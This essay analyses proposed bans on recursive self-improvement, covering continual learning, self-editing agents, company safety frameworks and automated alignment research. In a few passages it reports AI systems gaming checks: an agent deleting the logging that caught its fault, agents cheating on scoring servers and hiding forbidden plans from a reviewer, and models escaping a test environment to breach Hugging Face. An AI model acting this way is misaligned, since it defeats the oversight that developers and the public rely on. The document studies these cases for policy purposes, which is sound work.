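The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has suggested a rule that avoids defining the research. In a post that Willison (2026) reprinted, he proposes that the developer with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access to it. Howard thinks the frontier would then stay still by definition, but the second-placed developer could move it by using the top model to build a better one. He aimed the suggestion at companies that say they want to slow RSI down, though he doesn't want to slow it down himself.

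### One pipeline at two firms

Suppose that two firms improve their models through the same eight steps:

1. Choose an idea.
2. Design an experiment to test it.
3. Write the code.
4. Generate the training data.
5. Train a trial version of the model.
6. Grade the trial version.
7. Build the change into the current model and run safety tests.
8. Deploy the new model, which does the agents' work in the next round.

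At Firm A, people choose the idea, settle the design of the experiment and decide whether to deploy. At Firm B, agents do everything up to the last step, where a person signs off. At both firms the agents use the grades from step 6 to revise the code and data before anyone sees the results.

The agents' work takes two days at either firm. People at Firm A spend another eight days on their three decisions, so a round takes ten days and the firm can complete about 36 a year. The sign-off at Firm B takes an hour, which allows about 179 rounds a year. Each round cuts the cost of training by 1%, the size of AlphaEvolve's saving. Real rounds would take longer, and savings would get harder to find. The percentage limits in the table are invented for illustration.

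| Test | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| No found system improves another | Breach | Breach |
| No improvement at machine speed | Probably complies: people take eight days in ten | Probably a breach: people take one hour in 49 |
| At most 80% of steps without a person | Complies (63%) | Breach (88%) |
| At most 80% of code written by AI | Breach (100%) | Breach (100%) |
| Human approval of every step | Breach (three of eight) | Breach (one of eight) |
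| Human approval and assistance | Complies | Approval, but hardly any assistance |
| No closed loop between grades and code | Breach | Breach |
| No closed loop between one model and the next | Complies | Complies, if the sign-off is real |
| Gain of at most 10% a round | Complies (1%) | Complies (1%) |
| Gain of at most 50% a year | Complies (30%) | Breach (83%) |

ControlAI's found-system rule treats the two firms alike, although one is much more automated. But its June 2026 campaign piece, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, described RSI as AI systems improving other AIs "without human involvement". Neither firm fits that description, since even a human signature is a kind of involvement. A company accused under the rule could quote this narrower description in its defence.

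Firm B could also get round the limit on unreviewed steps without changing how it works. If it split its sign-off into three forms, it would have ten steps, three of them done by people, and the unreviewed share would fall from 88% to 70%. The yearly gain is harder to manipulate this way, but it shows a breach only after it has happened. Firm B would pass the 50% limit after 69 rounds, about 20 weeks into the year. A regulator could get an earlier warning from the length of each round, although Firm B could lengthen its rounds by leaving finished models unused for a while.

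### Approval in name only

The firms differ largely in what people do when they approve something. By the time Firm B's employee sees the new model, agents have chosen the idea, written the code, graded the result and run the safety tests. The employee has an hour to review a report, which the agents probably wrote too. To refuse, the employee would have to find a fault that the agents had missed or left out of the report. After a hundred rounds without trouble, most people would stop checking carefully.

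This could happen at Firm A too. If its agents present five ideas and recommend one, and people always take the recommendation, the eight days of deliberation only delay carrying out the agents' choice.

Some work at Anthropic already strains human review. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reviewing every fix at 15 minutes each would take one person 200 hours, or more than a month of work. Another employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

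Beyond a signature, Clymer and colleagues want developers to fully understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, and not to rely on AI to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. This is a better standard, but an inspector can't check understanding from a form. One option would be to slip faulty changes into the queue and count how many the approvers stop, much as airports test their X-ray operators with images of weapons. The count would help show whether an approver who has never refused a change has excellent agents or isn't reading the changes.

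### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, think developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself. They would rather build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments and analysing errors. They call this co-improvement. People build the first system and then keep working with it, so that each makes the other better at research. Developers would train AI to collaborate on research as they trained it to code, by writing benchmarks and creating data that improves the scores.

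They argue that co-improvement would be faster as well as safer. People and AI are currently good at different things, and past AI breakthroughs took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends, so a good partner should help. People who take part throughout also get more chances to steer the research. A fully autonomous system could go wrong because somebody specified its goal badly at the start.

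Keeping people involved speeds up the work only while they contribute something that AI lacks. Once they mostly slow it down, a developer in a race has a reason to remove them, and safety is the only argument left for keeping them.

Co-improvement doesn't settle where a ban should begin. ControlAI's strict rule would forbid it, because a found system still helps to improve a found system. The Beijing rule seems to permit it, since people both approve and assist. Firm A, unlike Firm B, could fairly claim to practise it.

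ControlAI would also object to where co-improvement leads. Weston and Foerster expect it, if successful, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, though with more human guidance along the way. They also expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. If so, the people at Firm A would have less to add each year, and the firm could come to work like Firm B without anyone deciding that it should. Weston and Foerster set no minimum for the human share of the work.

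## Systems that change themselves after training

An AI system can also improve without anyone training a successor. Developers usually release a model with fixed weights, but the agent built around it may take notes, write itself new tools or start further training of the model's weights. Researchers call it continual learning when a system keeps gaining knowledge or skills in this way. Some of these changes are ordinary product features, and a loosely worded ban on self-improving AI would outlaw them too.

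*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) describes self-improvement at several levels, from hardware and learning to code and goals. Turchin expected diminishing returns at each level, but thought that small gains at different levels could multiply, so a system might reach a mild form of superintelligence without any recursive loop.

### From notes to weights

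The shallowest change is a note in a memory file. If a user mentions that her company closes its accounts in March, the scaffold (the software that runs the system) can save that sentence and add it to the model's input in the next conversation. It can also save skills and instructions for tasks such as processing a refund. An agent with access to its own scaffold can rewrite it, for example by replacing its search tool. The deepest change is an update to the model's weights.

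| Change | What changes | Does it survive a restart? | Does it spread to other instances? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in memory | Text added to the model's input | Yes, if saved | Only to those that read the same notes | Delete the notes |
| Saved skills and instructions | Written procedures or small programs | Yes, if saved | Only to those that share the collection | Delete them or restore an older version |
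| Scaffold edits | The software around the model | Yes, if saved | To any that run the new code | Reinstall the old code |
| Weight updates | The model itself | Yes, if saved | To any that load the new weights | Reload the old weights |

Undoing a change is harder than it looks in the table, because somebody first has to notice that the change was bad. A person can read a list of notes and delete the one that causes trouble, but nobody can do that with weights, so the developer has to restore a version from before the problem and lose everything the model has learned since. Restoring an old version also doesn't undo what the changed system has already done, such as sending emails.

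Changes that leave a system's weights alone can make a large difference to what it does. *Learning on the Job*, a paper from July 2026, tested agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen. The model Mistral Large failed one task on all four attempts, then completed it on all four with stored instructions. On another task, its successes fell from two to none with stored instructions.

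### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

The experiment began with one simple agent, which had tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, a control program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The control program then tested the new version and kept it if it ran and could still edit code. The agents never changed the weights of the underlying models.

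After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a form of peer review. These features also helped when the researchers moved them to other models, so one agent's edits can help agents with different weights.

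Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. It did worse, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. That is a small case of recursive self-improvement. The final scores may slightly overstate how good the best agents are, though, because choosing the best of many versions on one benchmark partly selects for luck.

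In a separate run, an agent had to fix a fault in which it reported using tools it had not used. It got a perfect score by removing the logging that detected the fault.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not edit the control program that chose parents and maintained the archive. Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the procedure they use to produce modifications. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), which leaves less opportunity to test a change before it takes effect.

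### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training material. In one experiment, the model read a passage and listed its implications. A program trained the model on that list, then tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The researchers reinforced the lists that led to the best answers, so the model got better at writing material it could learn from. It answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

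A second experiment used visual puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples. A small model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use, such as how much each step should change its weights. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), against 20% for a model that had not learned to make these choices and 0% when the weights were not updated. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

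As SEAL's updates accumulated, the model got worse at earlier tasks, a common problem in continual learning. If learning from a new passage can damage what a model learned from an old one, it could presumably also damage the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

Results from 2026 are stronger in some respects, but no method is best at everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a sequence of changing tasks. Methods that revise the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later stages. Reinforcement learning during use absorbed changed facts most effectively but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

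*In-Cell Learning* (2026) addresses a different problem. Test results, security reviews and official sign-offs all refer to an exact file of weights, and an update makes them out of date. The method restricts learning to changes that leave the released file as it was, with a proof that training cannot go outside those limits. This guarantee does not resolve a regulator's worries about behaviour, because a system that has learned anything must behave differently in some situations, even though its file still matches the one reviewers approved.

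### Which changes a ban would cover

A ban on any self-modification would cover all four kinds of change, so a chatbot that remembered a user's name would breach it. If the law defined the "self" as the weights alone, it would allow memory, but it would also exempt the Darwin Gödel Machine, which more than doubled its scores without changing any weights.

Khanna's proposed bill instead singles out models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. This seems a better approach, because the danger of a change depends more on what it affects than on how deeply it alters the model. An agent could save a note telling future instances to finish a job even if the user asks them to stop. If they obeyed it, the note would have weakened a shutdown control. By contrast, a weight update that teaches a model this year's tax rates might do no harm.

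Containment and shutdown controls are usually ordinary software, such as network rules and an off switch, so an inspector can check whether an agent has altered them. Core objectives are much harder to check because, although a developer may write some of them into the model's instructions, others exist only as tendencies in weights that nobody can interpret. After an update like SEAL's, a regulator would have to compare the model's behavior before and after, and could easily fail to test the situations that matter.

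As reported, the clause also leaves out monitoring. Stan notes that an employee who disabled logging could face criminal penalties under the bill, but a model that removed its own logging, as the agent in the separate run did, might not breach the rule for models. The full text may well cover this case.

The clause is also hard to apply because it covers changes models make "on their own". SEAL's model wrote the training material, but the researchers' program carried out the training. A company selling such a system could argue that the company, not the model, had changed the weights. The bill's separate ban on recursive self-improvement might still apply. That ban would probably cover the Darwin Gödel Machine too, although its developers could argue that the model itself never improved.

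The Future of Life Institute (2025) suggested broader wording in its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, asking for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, "including those with self-improvement and self-replication capabilities". Under this wording, a system could be illegal before it had changed itself. The wording also leaves unclear whether every system capable of self-improvement would count as one that could escape control. If so, the moratorium could cover an ordinary coding agent with permission to edit its own files.

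### The objection from industrial controllers

The neural-network controllers in factories also adapt without a person approving each adjustment. Reynolds, the commenter who cited them in the discussion of closed-loop AI, adds that engineers limit how far, how fast and in which direction such a controller may change a setting. For example, a furnace controller might be allowed to change the gas supply by up to 2% a minute, but never to raise it above a fixed maximum.

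Reynolds gives no accident figures, but the objection to a ban on all adaptation is a good one, because decades of industrial use would be hard to explain if adaptation were dangerous in itself. Khanna's clause would permit the furnace as long as people set the target temperature and the controller could not disable the emergency shut-off.

Safe limits are harder to set for a language model than for a furnace controller. Engineers know which temperatures will damage a furnace, so they can directly limit what the controller does. Nobody knows how large a change to a model's weights is safe, and even a small one may matter a great deal in some rare situation. An agent can also take far more varied actions than opening and closing a valve. The closest equivalent is to limit its permissions, such as which files it may edit.

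### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect an approved medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some changes beforehand through a predetermined change control plan.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the risks. A plan can include updates that the software makes automatically, and the agency suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails" for these. The manufacturer must say whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients.

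One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original. In the example, the retrained software can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer can't add prediction to the device's approved uses without a new submission, because the plan contains no tests for it.

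A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized. Regulators can therefore enforce the rule before a patient is harmed.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, have updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on test data from patients outside the training set.

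Few other companies have tried this. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had a plan. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. The plans are therefore a good precedent for approving a company's changes in advance, but there is much less experience of letting a device update itself.

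### What would carry over to AI agents

A similar plan could let an agent rewrite its search and editing tools but not its permissions, logs or off switch. The developer would test each new version on tasks the agent had not seen, release it only if it passed, and keep the previous version ready. The FDA already asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test by reusing it. That question would apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tested successive versions on the same benchmarks.

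Frontier models lack the narrow purpose that limits how a medical device is used. The alarm's manufacturer needs permission before selling it as a predictor, and doctors have little reason to use it as one before then. But if an update made a frontier model better at finding security flaws, users could exploit that ability whether or not the developer advertised it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found that the FDA had apparently not authorised any device based on generative AI, so the agency has hardly tested its approach on models of this kind.

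A plan also has to describe what will change, which developers often can't know. *The Proposed Reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on the EU's rules, criticizes plans for innovative medical AI because they cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. The problem would be worse for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose purpose was to find improvements that its designers had not thought of. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The level of detail matters because a plan that allowed an agent to make "improvements to its tools" would hardly limit it.

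Testing every change would be impractical for systems that change constantly. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. A chatbot's notes may change after every conversation, and a note that is harmless in one task can be harmful in another. A regulator could approve the memory feature and restrict what it may store, but would have to accept most of the notes without seeing them.

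## Developers' plans for automated researchers

The bans on AI improving AI would outlaw something that leading developers say they are building. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached the first goal.

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements, and other figures in the post suggest it is slightly overstated. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half the cases, although human interns need supervision too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating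 its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the second, much more ambitious goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

OpenAI said that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn points out that, under this argument, more powerful AI is the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

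Anthropic has described the same outcome without setting a date. In June it warned that each version of Claude might soon build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. By November it was promoting this prospect to investors, predicting in a video transcribed by Willison (2026) that Claude will discover "compute multipliers" entirely by itself. (A fourfold multiplier lets a developer train the same model with a quarter of the computing.) Google also plans for this capability, at least in its safety framework, which covers models able to do the work of any of its AI research teams.

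### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A safety framework is a company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards the company will apply once a model crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research, but none bans models that cross them.

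| Threshold | What a model must do to cross it | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or deliver a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development as well |
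| Anthropic, automated R&D | Be able to replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, outside review of its risk report |
| Google, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |
| Google, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with even tighter security |

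OpenAI's automated intern sounds close to the High threshold. The Critical threshold is harder to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that the framework doesn't include a test for a "superhuman" research scientist or define which safeguards would be enough. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators when it assessed GPT-5.5.

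In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had hacking abilities at the Critical level, the highest threshold in its framework. It restricted the model to more secure research environments and began releasing it about a month later. A Critical rating for self-improvement might lead to tougher measures, but the framework would still allow the work to continue once OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient.

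Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. Its first version committed the company to pause if it could not put safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy later included a threshold for the ability to automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. The current version has no equivalent threshold. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

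The remaining threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is high. If progress normally multiplies the effective computing behind models by nine each year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81, or two years' progress in one. In July Anthropic added that a steady pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

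So far Anthropic has placed its models below the threshold. It said so of Claude Mythos 5 in June and of Claude Opus 5, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers. The case is less clear for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Four days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That looks very much like the second half of Anthropic's test, though the policy also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and the trend to point towards further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) headed the passage on this risk "We Are Being Gaslit Here" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety documentation.

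Google's framework lets the company keep developing a model after it crosses either threshold, even without the safety case, but requires the safety case before Google uses the model to automate AI research. Google's October finding of no significant acceleration suggests that Gemini 4 Argon is below the first threshold. Google recommends its strictest security level for full automation, but says the whole field would have to adopt it.

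### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The statement warned that automated AI research could get out of control, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

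The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By that evening, roughly 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind had signed, according to a count reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

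The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what would justify a slowdown or what form it should take. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. Some wanted more than the text requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and a colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

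Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but thought it understated the danger. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but expected that many of the signatories would not have signed it.

Other critics suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to protect established firms from competition. Anthropic rejects the charge. The statement is too vague to settle the matter. It is compatible with a limit on the most advanced models, which would bind the signatories first and let rivals catch up, but also with a licence that only the richest companies could afford, which would fit the accusation much better.

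A stronger complaint is that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. One reader of Mowshowitz's article observed that employees' letters are effective when they put pressure on management, whereas this one tried to change government policy. Unlike an ordinary engineer, Amodei can halt research, at least at Anthropic. The signatories answer that rivals would carry on. They could also have promised to stop if the others did. Anthropic had come close to this in June, when it supported a pause on condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms.

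### Anthropic's limits on its customers

That same month Anthropic tried to restrict other people's AI research. When it released Claude Fable 5, it announced that the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company said it added the new measures because recent models could speed up their own development.

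Anthropic planned to enforce the restriction by weakening Claude's answers without telling the customer, whereas Claude's refusals to help with cyberattacks were visible. It could do this by altering the customer's request, adjusting the model's internal signals or making small changes to its weights. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers were outraged, partly because a customer who got a bad answer would not know whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered. Willison reports that Anthropic then walked the policy back.

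Jeremy Howard responded to this episode by proposing that the leading developer bar itself from using its best model for frontier research. He thought Anthropic had done the opposite of what was safe by keeping its top model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. In his view, the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals.

The proposal is hard to rebut as a test of sincerity. Anthropic evidently thought it could identify frontier AI research among its customers' requests, so it could presumably do the same with requests from its own staff. The proposal is weaker as a way to slow AI down, because a rival could use Claude to overtake Anthropic. The rule works only if each new leader also stops, which requires the kind of agreement the companies say they lack.

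### The first day of a ban

If ControlAI's strict rule applied to OpenAI, the company would have to shut down the agents that write its training code and fix its failed experiments, along with the models that generate training data or grade other models' answers. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total effort would fall by about three quarters. The actual loss would probably be smaller, given how often people have to intervene, but researchers would notice it immediately. One team had stopped holding help sessions for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people still came.

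Anthropic would also have to switch off its automated code reviewer, at least for code that trains models, and so would lose a safeguard as well as speed.

Other versions of the ban would be much weaker or much stricter. OpenAI could keep most of its agents under the Beijing rule, since people still set the priorities and decide what to scale. Khanna's ban might not stop any work when it first took effect, depending on how the bill defines recursive self-improvement. The Sanders–Casar bill could require a developer to give up models it already has, because it bans possession as well as development.

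Developers would still use their chips under any of these rules. When OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power it devoted to certain training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. After a ban on automated research, a developer could move its chips to larger training runs designed by people. Unless the law also limited computing power, progress would slow by less than the loss of the agents suggests.

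### The cost of stopping alone

Developers mainly reply that if only one company stops, others will take the lead. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, while the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

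The reply has some merit, but companies can apply it too broadly. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI on its own paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it still launched Astra in September. That shows that a company can manage a short pause, but it is weak evidence about whether one could manage a year-long pause. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses its research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It promises no delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the case that worries people most.

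The reply is also an argument against stopping alone, and a law would not require any developer to do that. If Congress banned automated AI research, OpenAI would not lose ground to Anthropic, because both would have to obey. The remaining worry is that developers in China would be free to continue. MIRI's draft agreement therefore starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, also thinks those two countries would be enough to begin with.

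## Whether alignment research could be exempt

A ban on automated AI research would also stop AI systems from doing safety research, which developers consider a serious drawback. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating safety research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety work might otherwise fall behind.

The work in question is mostly alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their developers or users want. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals. An aligned system could be too unintelligent to do what it was asked, or could run a phishing campaign at a criminal's request.

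### The plan a ban would interrupt

OpenAI adopted the idea of automating alignment research early on. *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, an online essay, lists the three parts of the company's alignment plan: training models on human feedback, training models to help people judge other models' work, and training AI systems to do alignment research themselves. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to pursue the third. The team wanted to build a system that was as good as its own members at studying and directing other AIs. OpenAI later disbanded the team, but Anthropic has taken up the same goal.

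The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He warns that safety will fall behind if AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable while safety research depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He therefore wants developers to aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could presumably build this too, and could then use it to speed up the remaining alignment work. People may also be able to build it even if they could never solve the whole alignment problem unaided.

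Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating some kinds of alignment research than others. When progress can be measured with a number, such as how often a model lies, people can easily tell whether an AI's idea worked. Experimental work is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record of judging it. He worries most about conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest.

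AI systems already do some alignment work routinely. Carlsmith's earlier essay *AI for AI safety* mentions systems that grade outputs during training, label parts of neural networks and watch other models' reasoning for signs of cheating. A strict ban with no exemption could outlaw at least the grading.

### What the agents have achieved

In the April 2026 experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Claude agents easily outscored two people. The result is less clear-cut than it looks, because the agents cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. The agents could submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked, so some found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, the agents were supposed to train a model to recognise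 correct solutions with only a weaker model's guidance, but some just ran the solutions to see which worked.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one way of getting the model's judgements.

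In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score. It could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate check rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

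The agents' best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score on each of the ten faults, from 26% for agreeing with users to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task. They also improved results for all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

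Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents.

The study also found that agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. This suggests that a law could require people to choose the starting point without slowing such work much, though their choice might not improve it.

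In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit used to score it. Still, this is the clearest example of what an exemption would have to permit, because one frontier model was helping to train its successor.

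The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from an attempt they identified as cheating. However, the reviewer and the agents all ran on Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots.

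### Errors that reviewers miss

Alignment research is meant to help people find out whether they can trust AI systems. If an AI does the research, they need some reason to trust that AI before they can rely on its results. A scheming AI, meaning one that covertly pursues its own goal, could sabotage the work.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even without scheming. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It focuses on the final judgement about whether the next model is safe to deploy. Researchers can't measure this directly by putting a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm, so they have to infer it from honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and similar evidence, and they can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

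Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AIs doing alignment research to be harder to catch than those of human researchers. If training rewards work that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some may be errors no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is examining that this is a test. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully.

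Agents with the same weights and training are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose scheming seems as likely as not at first, and each of ten papers cuts the odds by two-thirds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 59,000. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is, the chance is about 5%. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of nearly 3,000, even if every paper reported its results correctly.

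In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but with a sufficiently powerful AI, the first sign of one could be a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues don't conclude that automation should stop, but they think agents must first learn to make these judgements reliably, and that no existing training method ensures this.

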